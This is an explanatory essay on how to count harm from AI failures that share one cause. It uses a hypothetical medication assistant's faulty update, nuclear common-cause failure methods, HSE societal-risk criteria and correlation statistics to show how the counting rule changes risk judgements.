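# Do AI failures that share one cause count as one disaster or as many accidents?

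## Why does it matter whether harm is counted as one event or many?

Risk analysts, insurers and lawmakers all need a unit for counting harm. For most accidents the unit is obvious. If a boiler explodes and kills five people, everyone records one accident with five deaths. The choice is harder with AI because the same model can run in thousands or millions of places at once. A single defect could kill people who live far apart, on different days, and each death might look like an ordinary mishap to the local doctor. An analyst could record those deaths as one large event because they share a cause, or as many small ones because the victims have little else in common.

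Whether harm is counted as one event or many can change how an AI failure is judged, because some risk criteria, laws and insurance contracts treat one large event quite differently from a thousand small ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists "single-model systemic risks", which follow from the wide adoption of one model, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes independent deployments that suffer losses together after one shared trigger. These terms identify the hazard, but they don't settle how many events such a failure amounts to.

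### A medication assistant with a million deployments

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that advises patients on their medicines. It has one million deployments, each an installation or use of the model in a particular setting, such as a clinic's computer or a patient's phone. Each year, each deployment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a fatal error. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected harm, or average toll over many such years, of ten deaths a year. These errors have local causes, such as a misread label in one place and a badly worded question in another.

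Then the company ships a faulty update, which perhaps removes the warning about two drugs that patients must never take together. Over the following year the update kills 1,000 people, each in a different town, on top of the usual ten. The update is a shared flaw, meaning a defect or vulnerability present in many deployments because they use the same model, data, component or update.

An occurrence is one instance of harm at one place and time, whatever caused it. No one disputes that the update produced 1,000 occurrences. An event is the unit counted under a risk criterion, law or contract, and can include one or more occurrences. Counting events requires an aggregation rule, which defines when to treat separate occurrences as one event.

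General risk standards leave the choice of counting rule open. *Event*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in ISO 31000, the international guidelines on risk management. It defines an event as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and a note adds that an event can have one or more occurrences, several causes and several consequences. The faulty update fits this definition whether it is counted as one event or as many.

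### When the grouping changes nothing

Linear summation adds up harms, giving each death the same weight whether it occurs alone or with others, so the aggregation rule doesn't affect the total. A thousand deaths count as 1,000 whether they occur in one event, a thousand events, or any number in between.

The same holds for expected harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the company ships an update this bad once in 1,000 years on average. Its 1,000 deaths average out to one a year, so the expected toll rises from ten deaths a year to eleven. The expected toll is eleven whether an analyst counts the update as one rare catastrophe or counts each death separately.

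Individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies from an activity in a given year, also does not depend on how deaths are grouped. If each deployment serves a single patient, the possibility of a bad update raises each patient's risk from 10 in a million to 11 in a million. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, puts the limit of what is tolerable at 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose a risk, and treats 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Both of the assistant's figures, 10 and 11 in a million, fall between these two levels.

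Whether harm is counted as one disaster or many accidents can change a decision about risk if the decision uses weights that grow with the size of an event, or limits that apply to each event separately. Both are in use or have been proposed. If every decision relied only on measures like those above, the distinction would just be a matter of labels.

### Weights that grow with the size of the event

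Disaster aversion means giving a death more weight when it is part of an event that kills many people. A common method scores an event that kills N people as N raised to a power greater than one. A power of one would give linear summation, which counts deaths.

In 1980, the expert committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety proposed a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). The committee wanted to give the industry an incentive to reduce the potential for catastrophe, and called for only "a small element of risk aversion". Used as an exponent, 1.2 still makes a large difference to the faulty update's score. A thousand deaths score 1,000 in total if each is counted as a separate event, but about 3,981 (1,000 to the power 1.2) if they are counted as one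 event.

Between those extremes, the score depends on how the rule groups deaths into events. The table is for a case in which the deaths are spread evenly across 50 regions and across ten pharmacy chains that use the assistant.

| What the rule treats as one event | Number of events | Deaths in each | Linear sum | Score at power 1.2 | Does any event reach 50 deaths? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
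| Each death | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| All deaths in one region | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,821 | No |
| All deaths at one pharmacy chain | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,512 | Yes |
| All deaths from the update | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,981 | Yes |

Each person's fate is the same in every row, but the amount a regulator would think worth spending on prevention differs. The committee tentatively suggested that operators should spend up to $5 million for each early death averted, after adjusting the number of deaths by its coefficient. At that rate, it would be worth spending about $19.9 billion to prevent the faulty update if the harm counts as one event, and $5 billion if it counts as a thousand.

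The committee's proposal also treated early and delayed deaths differently. A reactor accident can kill people near the plant quickly, and it can cause cancers that kill others years later. The committee applied the coefficient of 1.2 only to the early deaths and counted the delayed cancer deaths one for one, even though the same accident would cause both. This is relevant to scattered harm because even a body that favoured some disaster aversion did not extend it to every death with a common cause.

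None of this makes 1.2 an accepted standard. The committee offered its scheme for discussion, and the goals the Commission issued for trial in 1983 instead capped the added risk of death for people near a plant at 0.1 percent of the risk they already faced from other accidents or other causes of cancer. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued that there is too little justification for any formula that depends on the number of deaths alone.

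### Limits that apply to each event

Regulators more often set a limit on the risk of events that kill many people than give those events extra weight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed safety rules in industries such as aviation, shipping and nuclear power, and found that many have one threshold for individual risk and another for societal risk, meaning the risk that a single event kills a group of people. A separate limit for societal risk makes sense because an activity that is quite safe for each person could still kill hundreds in one event.

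The usual tool is the FN curve, a graph that plots the expected yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people against N. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the curve with total expected damage, a single number that doesn't show whether the damage comes from frequent small accidents or rare large ones.

The medication assistant's FN curve looks quite different under each aggregation rule, still assuming one such update every 1,000 years. If each death is its own event, the curve is at 11 events a year for N = 1 and at zero for anything larger. If the update is one event, the curve is at 10.001 a year for N = 1, then drops to 0.001 at N = 2 and stays there out to N = 1,000, forming a tail that the first curve lacks. Adding up the heights at every value of N gives the expected number of deaths a year, which is 11 for both curves.

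HSE's criterion for societal risk applies to that tail. For a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, HSE proposed to regard the risk of an accident that kills 50 people or more in a single event as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on ministers' judgment that the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements.

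Whether the assistant meets the criterion depends on how the faulty update is counted. If the update is one event, it kills far more than 50 people, and at 1 in 1,000 a year it happens five times as often as the criterion allows, so the risk is intolerable. If it is a thousand events of one death each, no event reaches 50 deaths, and the criterion would not apply even if the company shipped such an update every year. The assistant's ordinary errors also kill 50 people every five years without any event coming near that threshold. A limit of this kind is therefore more sensitive to the counting rule than a weight is, because merging deaths has no effect until an event reaches 50, at which point the criterion applies.

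This is a thought experiment, because HSE wrote the criterion for major industrial installations and warned that it may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE counts a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods, as a "single major industrial activity", so one activity can run through many towns. But the deaths must still fall in a single event. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance on sites with major accident hazards, quotes a description of societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go", which does not easily fit a thousand deaths spread over a year and a thousand towns.

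HSE described the criterion's numbers as guidelines to be used with common sense, so the criterion is not an automatic ban. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that its policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the risk is purely societal. The framework is still in place. In 2025 HSE was moving it to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

The single point at 50 deaths also doesn't set a limit for larger events. One simple way to extend it is to require that an accident ten times as deadly be ten times as rare, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. An event with 1,000 deaths would then have to be rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year. Extended to single deaths, the same line would allow only one fatal accident in a hundred years, and ten single deaths a year would exceed that limit a thousandfold, so a line meant for one factory is a poor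 guide to a product with a million deployments. Regulators also disagree about the limit for large events. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

They are interested in whether AI companies and their regulators should adopt thresholds of this type, and think the case may be especially strong where single events cause large-scale harm. Applying such a threshold to the faulty update would require a rule for aggregating harms, and there is no established practice to borrow one from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examined the related problem of combining different kinds of AI risk, such as cyberattacks and discrimination, into one decision about a system. It found that developers' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately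 and often omit the method for combining them or leave it implicit.

### Cause, event and moral weight

Arguments about cases like this one easily run together three questions that can have different answers.

Investigators could establish whether the failures share a cause by comparing the assistant's advice before and after the update and checking whether each death resulted from the missing warning. When several components fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Finding a shared cause does not oblige an insurer or a regulator to count the harm in any particular way.

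Whether the deaths count as one event depends on how a rule defines an event. Under a contract that defines it as all harm from one software version, the deaths caused by the update are one event, but under a contract that defines it as all harm at one address within three days, they are a thousand. A rule can also group deaths that have no common cause. If it counts everything that goes wrong with the assistant in a calendar month as one event, the victim of a misread label in March belongs to the same event as the update's victims that month. The same deaths can be one event for the company's insurer and a thousand for its regulator without either being wrong.

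Whether harm is morally worse when it counts as one event is an ethical question that the wording of a contract cannot answer. Someone who accepts linear summation can agree that the update caused all the deaths and that the policy treats them as a single event, yet still hold that they are exactly as bad as a thousand unrelated deaths. Someone who is averse to disasters has to say what makes disasters worse. If the reason is that a community loses many of its members at once, the deaths from the update, one to a town, are no worse than deaths in ordinary accidents. If the reason is that one careless decision killed a thousand people, the deaths are worse even though they are spread across many towns.

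## What makes many failures one common-cause failure?

Nuclear engineers developed the analysis of common-cause failure because their plants rely on spare equipment. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, so a plant has more pumps than it needs, and diesel generators to run them if the grid fails. If each pump fails to start one time in 100 and the failures are independent, two pumps should both fail only one time in 10,000. But a bad batch of bearings or a mistake in the maintenance instructions can disable both. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) says that most risk assessments completed shortly before it had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage.

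### The four criteria

The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants. The NRC's manual for the analysts who compile it sets four criteria, and a group of failures must meet all of them:

1. Two or more components fail, degrade, or have a defect that would make them fail when needed.
2. They do so close enough together in time to put the success of their mission in doubt.
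3. The failures have a single shared cause, and a coupling mechanism connects them.
4. The failures lie within the component's boundary, which analysts draw in advance around, for example, a pump together with its motor and circuit breaker.

The fourth criterion excludes some failures that most people would say have a common cause. If two pumps stop because they lost the same electricity supply, analysts do not record a common-cause failure. They include the supply itself in the plant's risk model, where its loss stops both pumps. Common-cause analysis is for shared weaknesses that the model doesn't already represent.

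The mission in the second criterion is the job that a risk assessment assigns to the equipment, usually for 24 hours. For equipment that is running, or whose faults show at once, the manual gives two failures full weight if they occur within one mission time of each other. The weight drops to 0.5 if they are up to two mission times apart and to 0.1 if they are up to three. Failures further apart do not count as a common-cause failure.

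Standby equipment needs a different rule, because an idle generator can be broken for weeks before anyone notices. For this equipment, the manual counts successful tests instead of hours. If two generators fail in the same round of tests, the failures get full weight. If the second generator passed one test after the first one failed, the weight is 0.5. After two passes, it is 0.1, and more than two rule out a common-cause failure. Since plants test these generators monthly and may run a test up to 25 percent late, the manual recommends grouping failure reports that fall within 39 days of each other.

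Analysts also score their confidence that the failures share a cause as 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1. In one of the manual's examples, two check valves stuck, apparently because of wear in the first and misalignment in the second. Investigators traced the misalignment to inadequate repair instructions, which might also have caused the wear, so the pair gets 0.5. Whether two failures share a cause therefore depends partly on how far back an investigator looks, which makes it harder to decide which cause to count by.

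### Root cause and coupling factor

A root cause is the basic reason a component fails. A coupling factor is something the components have in common that exposes them all to that cause. In one case in the manual, two diesel generators failed because small metal pins in their exhaust systems had become brittle. The root cause was a fault in how the pins were made, and the coupling factor was that both generators had pins made by the same process. In another case, a cooling pump overheated because someone had misaligned it with its motor, and eleven days later a second pump did the same. The manual attributes the coupling to the maintenance staff, who worked on both pumps.

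The faulty update to the medication assistant has both elements. Suppose the company retrained its model on data that contained a mistake, and the new version stopped warning about the two drugs. The mistake in the data is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that every deployment installed the same version. If a clinic had instead removed the warning by changing its own settings, patients there could have died in the same way, but the error could not have spread to other clinics.

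Root causes and coupling need different defences. Measures against root causes make each component more reliable, but as the NRC manual points out, they do not necessarily reduce the fraction of failures that come from a common cause. Stricter testing before release would mean fewer bad updates, but any that got through would still reach all million deployments. Defences against coupling include using different designs, different staff and staggered maintenance. The equivalent for the assistant is a staged release. At the example's death rate, a bad update that went to 10,000 deployments first would kill about ten people a year instead of 1,000 while the flaw stayed hidden.

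### The beta factor

The simplest way to calculate the effect of a shared cause is to split each component's failures into those with shared causes and those without. Let Q be the probability that a pump fails when needed, and let β, the beta factor, be the share of Q that comes from causes the pump shares with the other pump. Suppose Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, a value of β that the IAEA guide offers as presumably cautious for a first screening.

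The probability of a failure from a shared cause is then βQ = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and in the model such a failure always disables both pumps. Each pump also fails from its own causes with probability (1 − β)Q = 0.009, so the probability that both do so independently is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. That is nearly eleven times the figure for independent pumps, and shared causes account for over nine-tenths of it.

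The same method works for larger groups:

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

A third pump makes the system 100 times safer if the failures are independent, but only about 7 percent safer if a tenth of each pump's failures are shared. After the second pump, reducing this shared fraction, β, helps much more than adding another pump of the same kind.

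### What the alpha factors add

The beta-factor model has no place for a shared cause that disables two pumps out of four. The alpha-factor model does, and it is now one of the two main models in nuclear risk assessment. As Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define it, each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail out of a group of m:

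αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + … + nm)

Here nk is the number of events in which k components failed from the same cause. Suppose a group of four generators has had 100 failure events. One generator failed in 97 of them, a pair failed in two, and all four failed in one. Then α1 is 0.97, α2 is 0.02, α3 is zero and α4 is 0.01. Each event counts once, whether it disables one generator or all four.

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports 153.4 independent failures and one common-cause failure of emergency diesel generators to start at US plants between 2006 and 2020. (The number is fractional because analysts give some failures partial weight.) From these data alone, the common-cause share for a pair of generators is 1 in 154.4, or 0.0065. One event is little evidence, so the analysts combine the data with a prior, a starting estimate based on all types of component.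 The prior is about 0.02, weighted as if it came from 22.9 earlier events, 0.47 of them common-cause failures. Together, the prior and the data give 1.47 common-cause failures in 177.3 events, or 0.0083.

They list the same figure as the beta factor for a pair of generators. If each generator failed to start one time in 100, both would fail about one time in 5,500, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The factor is highly uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 0.0009 to 0.0216. At the top of that range, both would fail about one time in 3,200.

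For a group of four generators, the estimates are 0.0038 for exactly two failing, 0.0023 for three and 0.0012 for all four, all much lower than the screening value of 0.1. Common-cause failures in the database fell from about 33 a year for 1997 to 2001 to about three a year for 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues warn that the estimates will get harder to make as the events become rarer.

They also estimate the alpha factors separately by cause. Before they add data on a particular component, their estimates for environmental causes, such as debris in the water or extreme temperatures, are two to three times higher than the general ones. Estimates for design causes, the group closest to a flaw in a shared AI model, are 40 to 80 percent higher, and those for causes inside a single component, such as wear, are about half the general figure. A design error that makes one component fail is therefore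 more likely than wear to affect the neighbouring component too.

### Programs written by different people

The obvious defence against a shared design is to use different ones. The IAEA guide generally treats fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure, though it warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. The Airbus A310 was an early example, with two different programs controlling its slats and flaps. When their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself and the crew had to use backup procedures.

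The method depends on programs by different people failing independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s with students at two American universities. The students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it.

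Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that their model of independent failure implies. Eight versions failed together on two cases. About a fifth of the nearly 19,000 individual failures happened on a case where at least one other version also failed.

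About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Some of the students had checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Four had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. The students had not copied each other, and the coupling factor, if there was one, was the problem itself, since some parts of a task may be hard in a way that leads different people to make the same mistake.

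The experiment covered one small program, whose versions ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their courses. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it fails. Interest in the method has revived because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one model writes all the versions from the same specification, there is even less reason to assume that they fail independently. How strongly failures correlate across different AI models has to be measured.

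### From components to whole plants

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi had serious accidents, and the authorities had to decide how many accidents to record. Japan's nuclear safety agency first rated each unit separately, at Level 5 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. On 12 April it provisionally replaced these ratings with a single Level 7 for all three, as Dalton (2011) reported in *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*. Level 7 is the top of the scale, for a major release with widespread effects on health and the environment. Unit 4 kept a separate Level 3 rating.

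The whole site had been flooded by one tsunami, and the rating changed because the agency revised its estimate of the consequences. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* quotes the agency's reason, a new calculation of the total iodine-131 and caesium-137 discharged from the plant. A combined total suits a site where several reactors release radioactive material into the same surroundings. But the agency did not group failures by cause alone. If it had, unit 4 would have belonged to the same event as the others, and so might the incidents at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, which had their own ratings.

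Multi-unit risk analysis estimates how often several reactors on a site would have accidents together, which a risk model of one reactor cannot show. The NRC's models for assessing events at US plants mostly cover common-cause failure among the spare components of one system in one reactor unit. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, which describes the models as of January 2025, sets out when analysts should look across units. At one plant with two units, each unit has two diesel generators, and any of the four can supply either unit. Analysts should therefore put all four in one common-cause group and also keep a group for each modelled unit's own pair.

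At another plant, both units have generators from the same manufacturer. The guidance does not group these generators across units, because a shared design is not enough when neither unit can draw on the other's generators.

The NRC's database similarly records common-cause failures by reactor unit, because each reactor has its own safety systems. If all four generators at a two-unit site have the same defective design, the analysts record two common-cause failures, one for each unit.

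NRC staff reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found only ten that affected similar components in different units at about the same time. This suggests that coupling is usually weaker between units than within one. Ice or marine life in the cooling water may be an exception, because it can block the intakes of several units at once. The review was preliminary and could have missed cases in which a single component failed in each unit, since neither unit would have had a common-cause failure of its own.

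Until better estimates are available, the NRC recommends multiplying the alpha factors for joint failure by 0.1 when a group spans more than one reactor unit. In its example, the probability that all four generators fail while running drops from 46 to 4.6 in a million. The 0.1 multiplier is a judgement, and the NRC asks analysts to test how much their results depend on it. Ma and colleagues report plans to search for common-cause failures by site instead of by unit.

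### Deployments that do not back each other up

Most of the four criteria can be applied to the faulty update. All million deployments lost the warning when they installed it, and the first criterion requires only a defect that would cause a failure when the warning was needed. The common-cause failure so defined includes the roughly 999,000 deployments where nobody died. The mistake in the training data is the shared cause, and the identical software is the coupling mechanism.

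The boundary of each deployment is less clear. If the company installs a copy of the model on each phone or clinic computer, the copies resemble generators with the same bad pins. If every deployment sends its questions to one model on the company's servers, the model resembles an electricity supply shared by two pumps, which the nuclear analysts would model separately. Ma and colleagues make this distinction for digital control systems. When redundant programs with the same function fail together, they call this an internal common-cause failure. When one digital failure disables several components, perhaps with different functions, they do not regard it as common-cause failure in the traditional sense. An analyst of AI failures could still call the failures common-cause by counting the shared model as part of each deployment, but the same patients would have died either way.

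A deeper difference is that the pumps in one system all protect against the same accident, while most deployments of the assistant serve different people. The core is in danger only if too many pumps fail, so a shared cause of failure makes the accident more likely. When two deployments fail, two patients may die, but neither deployment was a backup for the other. If the risk per deployment stays the same, a shared flaw changes how deaths cluster but not the expected number.

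The beta factor still has a meaning here. In the example, each patient's yearly risk of death from the assistant is 11 in a million, of which 1 in a million comes from bad updates, so β is 1/11, or about 9 percent. But in the beta-factor model, a shared cause makes every component fail. The model would therefore have bad updates kill all one million patients once in a million years, whereas in the example they kill 1,000 patients once in 1,000 years.

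The alpha-factor model can describe the smaller event, but it produces a very different percentage. With ten single deaths a year and one bad update every 1,000 years, the update accounts for 9 percent of the deaths but only about 0.01 percent of the failure events. Both figures are correct, so anyone who cites a "common-cause share" for AI has to state whether it is a share of events or of harm. The nuclear estimates are also no guide to the size of these numbers, because Ma and Kvarfordt's tables stop at groups of eight components.

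The nuclear method applies fully where deployments back each other up. Suppose one copy of the assistant checks a prescription at the clinic and another checks it at the pharmacy. If each misses a dangerous combination one time in 100, the calculation for two pumps applies unchanged, and a beta factor of 0.1 raises the chance that both miss it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 925. An update that removes the warning from both copies makes the second check useless for those drugs. Buying the second assistant from another company may not help if both products use the same underlying model. The IAEA guide warns about this problem of identical parts. The NRC paper describes a similar nuclear case from 1998, when the shaft seals failed in two pumps with different drives, one electric and one steam.

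Some deployments that don't back each other up still share a fallback. If the assistant stops working at one clinic, its patients can phone a regional pharmacists' helpline. If it stops at 200 clinics on the same morning, the helpline may be overwhelmed, and this may harm patients who would have been safe if the outages had happened on different days. Timing matters here for the same reason as in a nuclear plant.

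### What replaces the mission time

Mission time has a direct equivalent when one deployment backs up another. For the clinic and the pharmacy, it is the time between the prescription and the first dose, because a check after that comes too late. Patients in separate towns share no such period. A deployment's failure in April does not make a death from another deployment in May any better or worse. According to the NRC manual, failures from a shared cause have "little or no significance from a reliability point of view" if they do not affect the mission. That would be true of most of the deaths from the update.

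Sorting the deaths into 24-hour periods would split them into groups of two or three for no reason connected with the assistant. The manual's rule for standby equipment is a better model, because the missing warning also stays hidden until someone needs it. The equivalent of the mission time would be an exposure window, which opens when a deployment installs the faulty update and closes when someone removes the flaw. A death in January and another in December could then belong to the same common-cause failure if no test in between had shown that the warning was working. The test would have to involve the two drugs, since a correct answer about another medicine would not show that this warning worked.

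This window identifies the failures that the flaw could have caused, whereas a mission time identifies failures that are worse because they happen together. The window's length varies between deployments. If a clinic installs a corrected version in June, its window closes then, but a phone that nobody updates could remain exposed for years.

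## What does a shared flaw do to the total harm?

The medication assistant could kill an average of ten people a year with or without a shared flaw. The flaw changes how much the toll in any one year can differ from that average. We can see by how much if we compare two versions of the assistant with the same average.

### Two assistants with the same average

In the independent version, every fatal error has its own local cause, so the yearly total closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, unrelated events happen in a fixed period. The variance of a Poisson distribution (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, which is 10 here. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 3.2. About 96 percent of years would have between 4 and 16 deaths. The chance of 50 or more in one year is about 2 in 10 billion billion.

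In the shared-flaw version, ordinary errors kill an average of nine people a year instead of ten. The faulty update has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing about 1,000 people, which adds about one expected death a year, so both versions have a mean of ten. A tenth of each patient's risk now comes from a shared cause, so the beta factor is 0.1.

The variance is now about 1,009. Ordinary errors contribute 9 and the update contributes about 1,000, which is its probability (0.001) times the square of its death toll. The standard deviation rises tenfold, to about 32.

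| | Independent version | Shared-flaw version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Median year | 10 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 32 |
| Toll that 99 percent of years do not exceed | 18 | 17 |
| Average toll in the worst 1 percent of years | 19 | 117 |
| Chance of 50 or more deaths in a year | 2 in 10 billion billion | 1 in 1,000 |

In most years the shared-flaw version looks slightly safer. Ten years of records would have a 99 percent chance of containing no bad update, and without one they would show about 90 deaths instead of 100. That difference is too small to distinguish from luck, and it is misleading because the shared-flaw version isn't actually safer.

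Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, models this kind of trade-off, in which replacing one step of a process with AI can lower the average error but add a small chance of extreme failure. The model is a mixture of two distributions. The outcome usually comes from an ordinary distribution borrowed from a similar technology, but with a small probability it comes from a distribution of extreme failures. Because there is little data on AI failures, experts may have to set that probability by judgement until records accumulate. The 1 in 1,000 for the faulty update is the same sort of assumption.

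The fourth and fifth rows of the table show value at risk and expected shortfall, two measures Perrier takes from finance. Value at risk leaves out everything beyond the chosen percentile, so at 99 percent it is slightly lower for the version with the flaw. Expected shortfall averages the worst cases and is six times higher for that version. Anyone who summarises an AI system's risk in one number therefore needs to check whether a 1 in 1,000 event can affect that number.

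### How a tiny correlation adds up

The same result follows from the pairwise correlation, r, which measures how strongly two deployments tend to fail together and in cases like this one ranges from 0 to 1. Each deployment has the value 1 if it makes a fatal error during the year and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability of a fatal error is p, the variance of that value is p(1 − p).

The yearly death toll is the sum of these values over all N deployments. The variance of a sum has two parts. One is the sum of the N separate variances, Np(1 − p). The other is the sum of the covariances, one for each ordered pair of different deployments. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and each has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives:

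Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)r p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If failures are independent, r is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is 10. If r is 0.0001, the bracket is 1 + 999,999 × 0.0001, or about 101. Most people would round that correlation down to zero, but it multiplies the variance by about 100 because a million deployments form about a trillion ordered pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

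The faulty update produces almost exactly this correlation. In a bad year, each deployment has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error, so the chance that two given deployments both fail is about 1 in a million. The chance of a bad year is 1 in 1,000, so the yearly chance of a double failure is about 1 in a billion. Coincidences between ordinary errors raise it to 1.1 in a billion. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.1 in a billion. The difference, 1 in a billion, is the covariance. Dividing it by p(1 − p), which is about 0.00001, gives a correlation of 0.0001.

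The effect of r depends heavily on the number of deployments. The last two columns below give the standard deviation as a multiple of the mean.

| Deployments | Mean deaths a year | Variance multiplied by | Relative spread if r = 0 | Relative spread if r = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.01 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 10 | 101 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
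| 100 million | 1,000 | 10,001 | 0.03 | 3.2 |

If failures are independent, adding deployments makes the yearly toll more predictable relative to its size, which is the averaging that insurers rely on. With r at 0.0001, the relative spread levels off at about 3.2 (the square root of r/p), however many deployments the company adds. With only a hundred deployments, this correlation makes no practical difference, so a pilot study in a hundred clinics could measure the error rate without bias and still be no guide to the spread of harm at full scale.

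The formula doesn't reveal the shape of the distribution, though. Quite different flaws can have the same mean, variance and pairwise correlation:

| Yearly chance of the flaw | Deaths it causes | Ordinary deaths a year | Standard deviation | Chance of 50 or more deaths in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 318 | 6.8 | 32 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 32 | 1 in 1,000 |
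| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 32 | 1 in 100,000 |

The chance of a disaster differs a thousandfold between the top and bottom rows. An analyst who knows r exactly still needs to know whether it comes from fairly common flaws with limited reach or from a very rare flaw that affects a large share of patients.

### Why tests in pairs miss the flaw

A safety team might try to check for shared failures by sorting all million deployments into 500,000 pairs and looking for pairs in which both make a fatal error in the same year. But in an ordinary year the failures are independent, so the true correlation in that year's data is zero, and no statistical technique could detect the underlying correlation of 0.0001 from it.

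Even in the year of the faulty update, the team would probably learn little from its pairs. With 500,000 pairs and a 1 in a million chance of a double failure in each, it should expect about 0.5 double failures. But total deaths that year would rise from about nine to more than 1,000, and anyone who added them up would notice.

Testing the mechanism works better than either method. Since every deployment runs the same software, a tester who asks one copy about the two dangerous drugs learns how all million copies will answer. But it is hard to know which question to ask, and a thousand copies passing an incomplete test provide hardly more evidence than one copy passing it.

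### Both versions against the HSE criterion

The independent version meets HSE's criterion for societal risk however a regulator counts events, because none of its local causes kills 50 people. The shared-flaw version meets it if each death counts as a separate event, but if the update counts as one event, the risk is five times the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. Both versions have the same expected number of deaths and the same risk to each patient, so the result depends entirely on whether deaths are clustered and whether a cluster counts as one event under the rule.

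One flaw in the last table, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, passes easily even when failures are counted by cause. It would fail the straight-line extension described earlier, which requires an event of that size to be rarer than 1 in a million a year.

A regulator could avoid the question of cause by treating each year's deaths as one event, but whether a product stayed under the limit would then depend mostly on how widely people used it. For these two assistants, the result would be the same as counting by cause. But if the independent version grew to ten million deployments, it would kill about 100 people a year and always exceed the limit, even though each patient's risk was unchanged and the errors still had nothing in common.

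The company also couldn't show from experience alone that it meets the criterion by cause. To be 95 percent confident that bad updates happen less often than once in 5,000 years, it would need about 15,000 years of operation without one. Any claim to meet the criterion must therefore rest on a model of how flaws arise and get past testing, and the claim can't be more reliable than that model.

### How much the size weight matters

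If a rule gives large events extra weight, the result depends on the exponent as well as the counting rule. Counted by cause, the shared-flaw version has an expected weighted harm of 9, from nine single deaths that score 1 each, plus 0.001 times the score of an event with 1,000 deaths.

| Exponent | Score of one event with 1,000 deaths | Expected weighted harm a year | Share from the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
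| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 3,981 | 13 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 31,623 | 41 | 78% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,009 | 99% |

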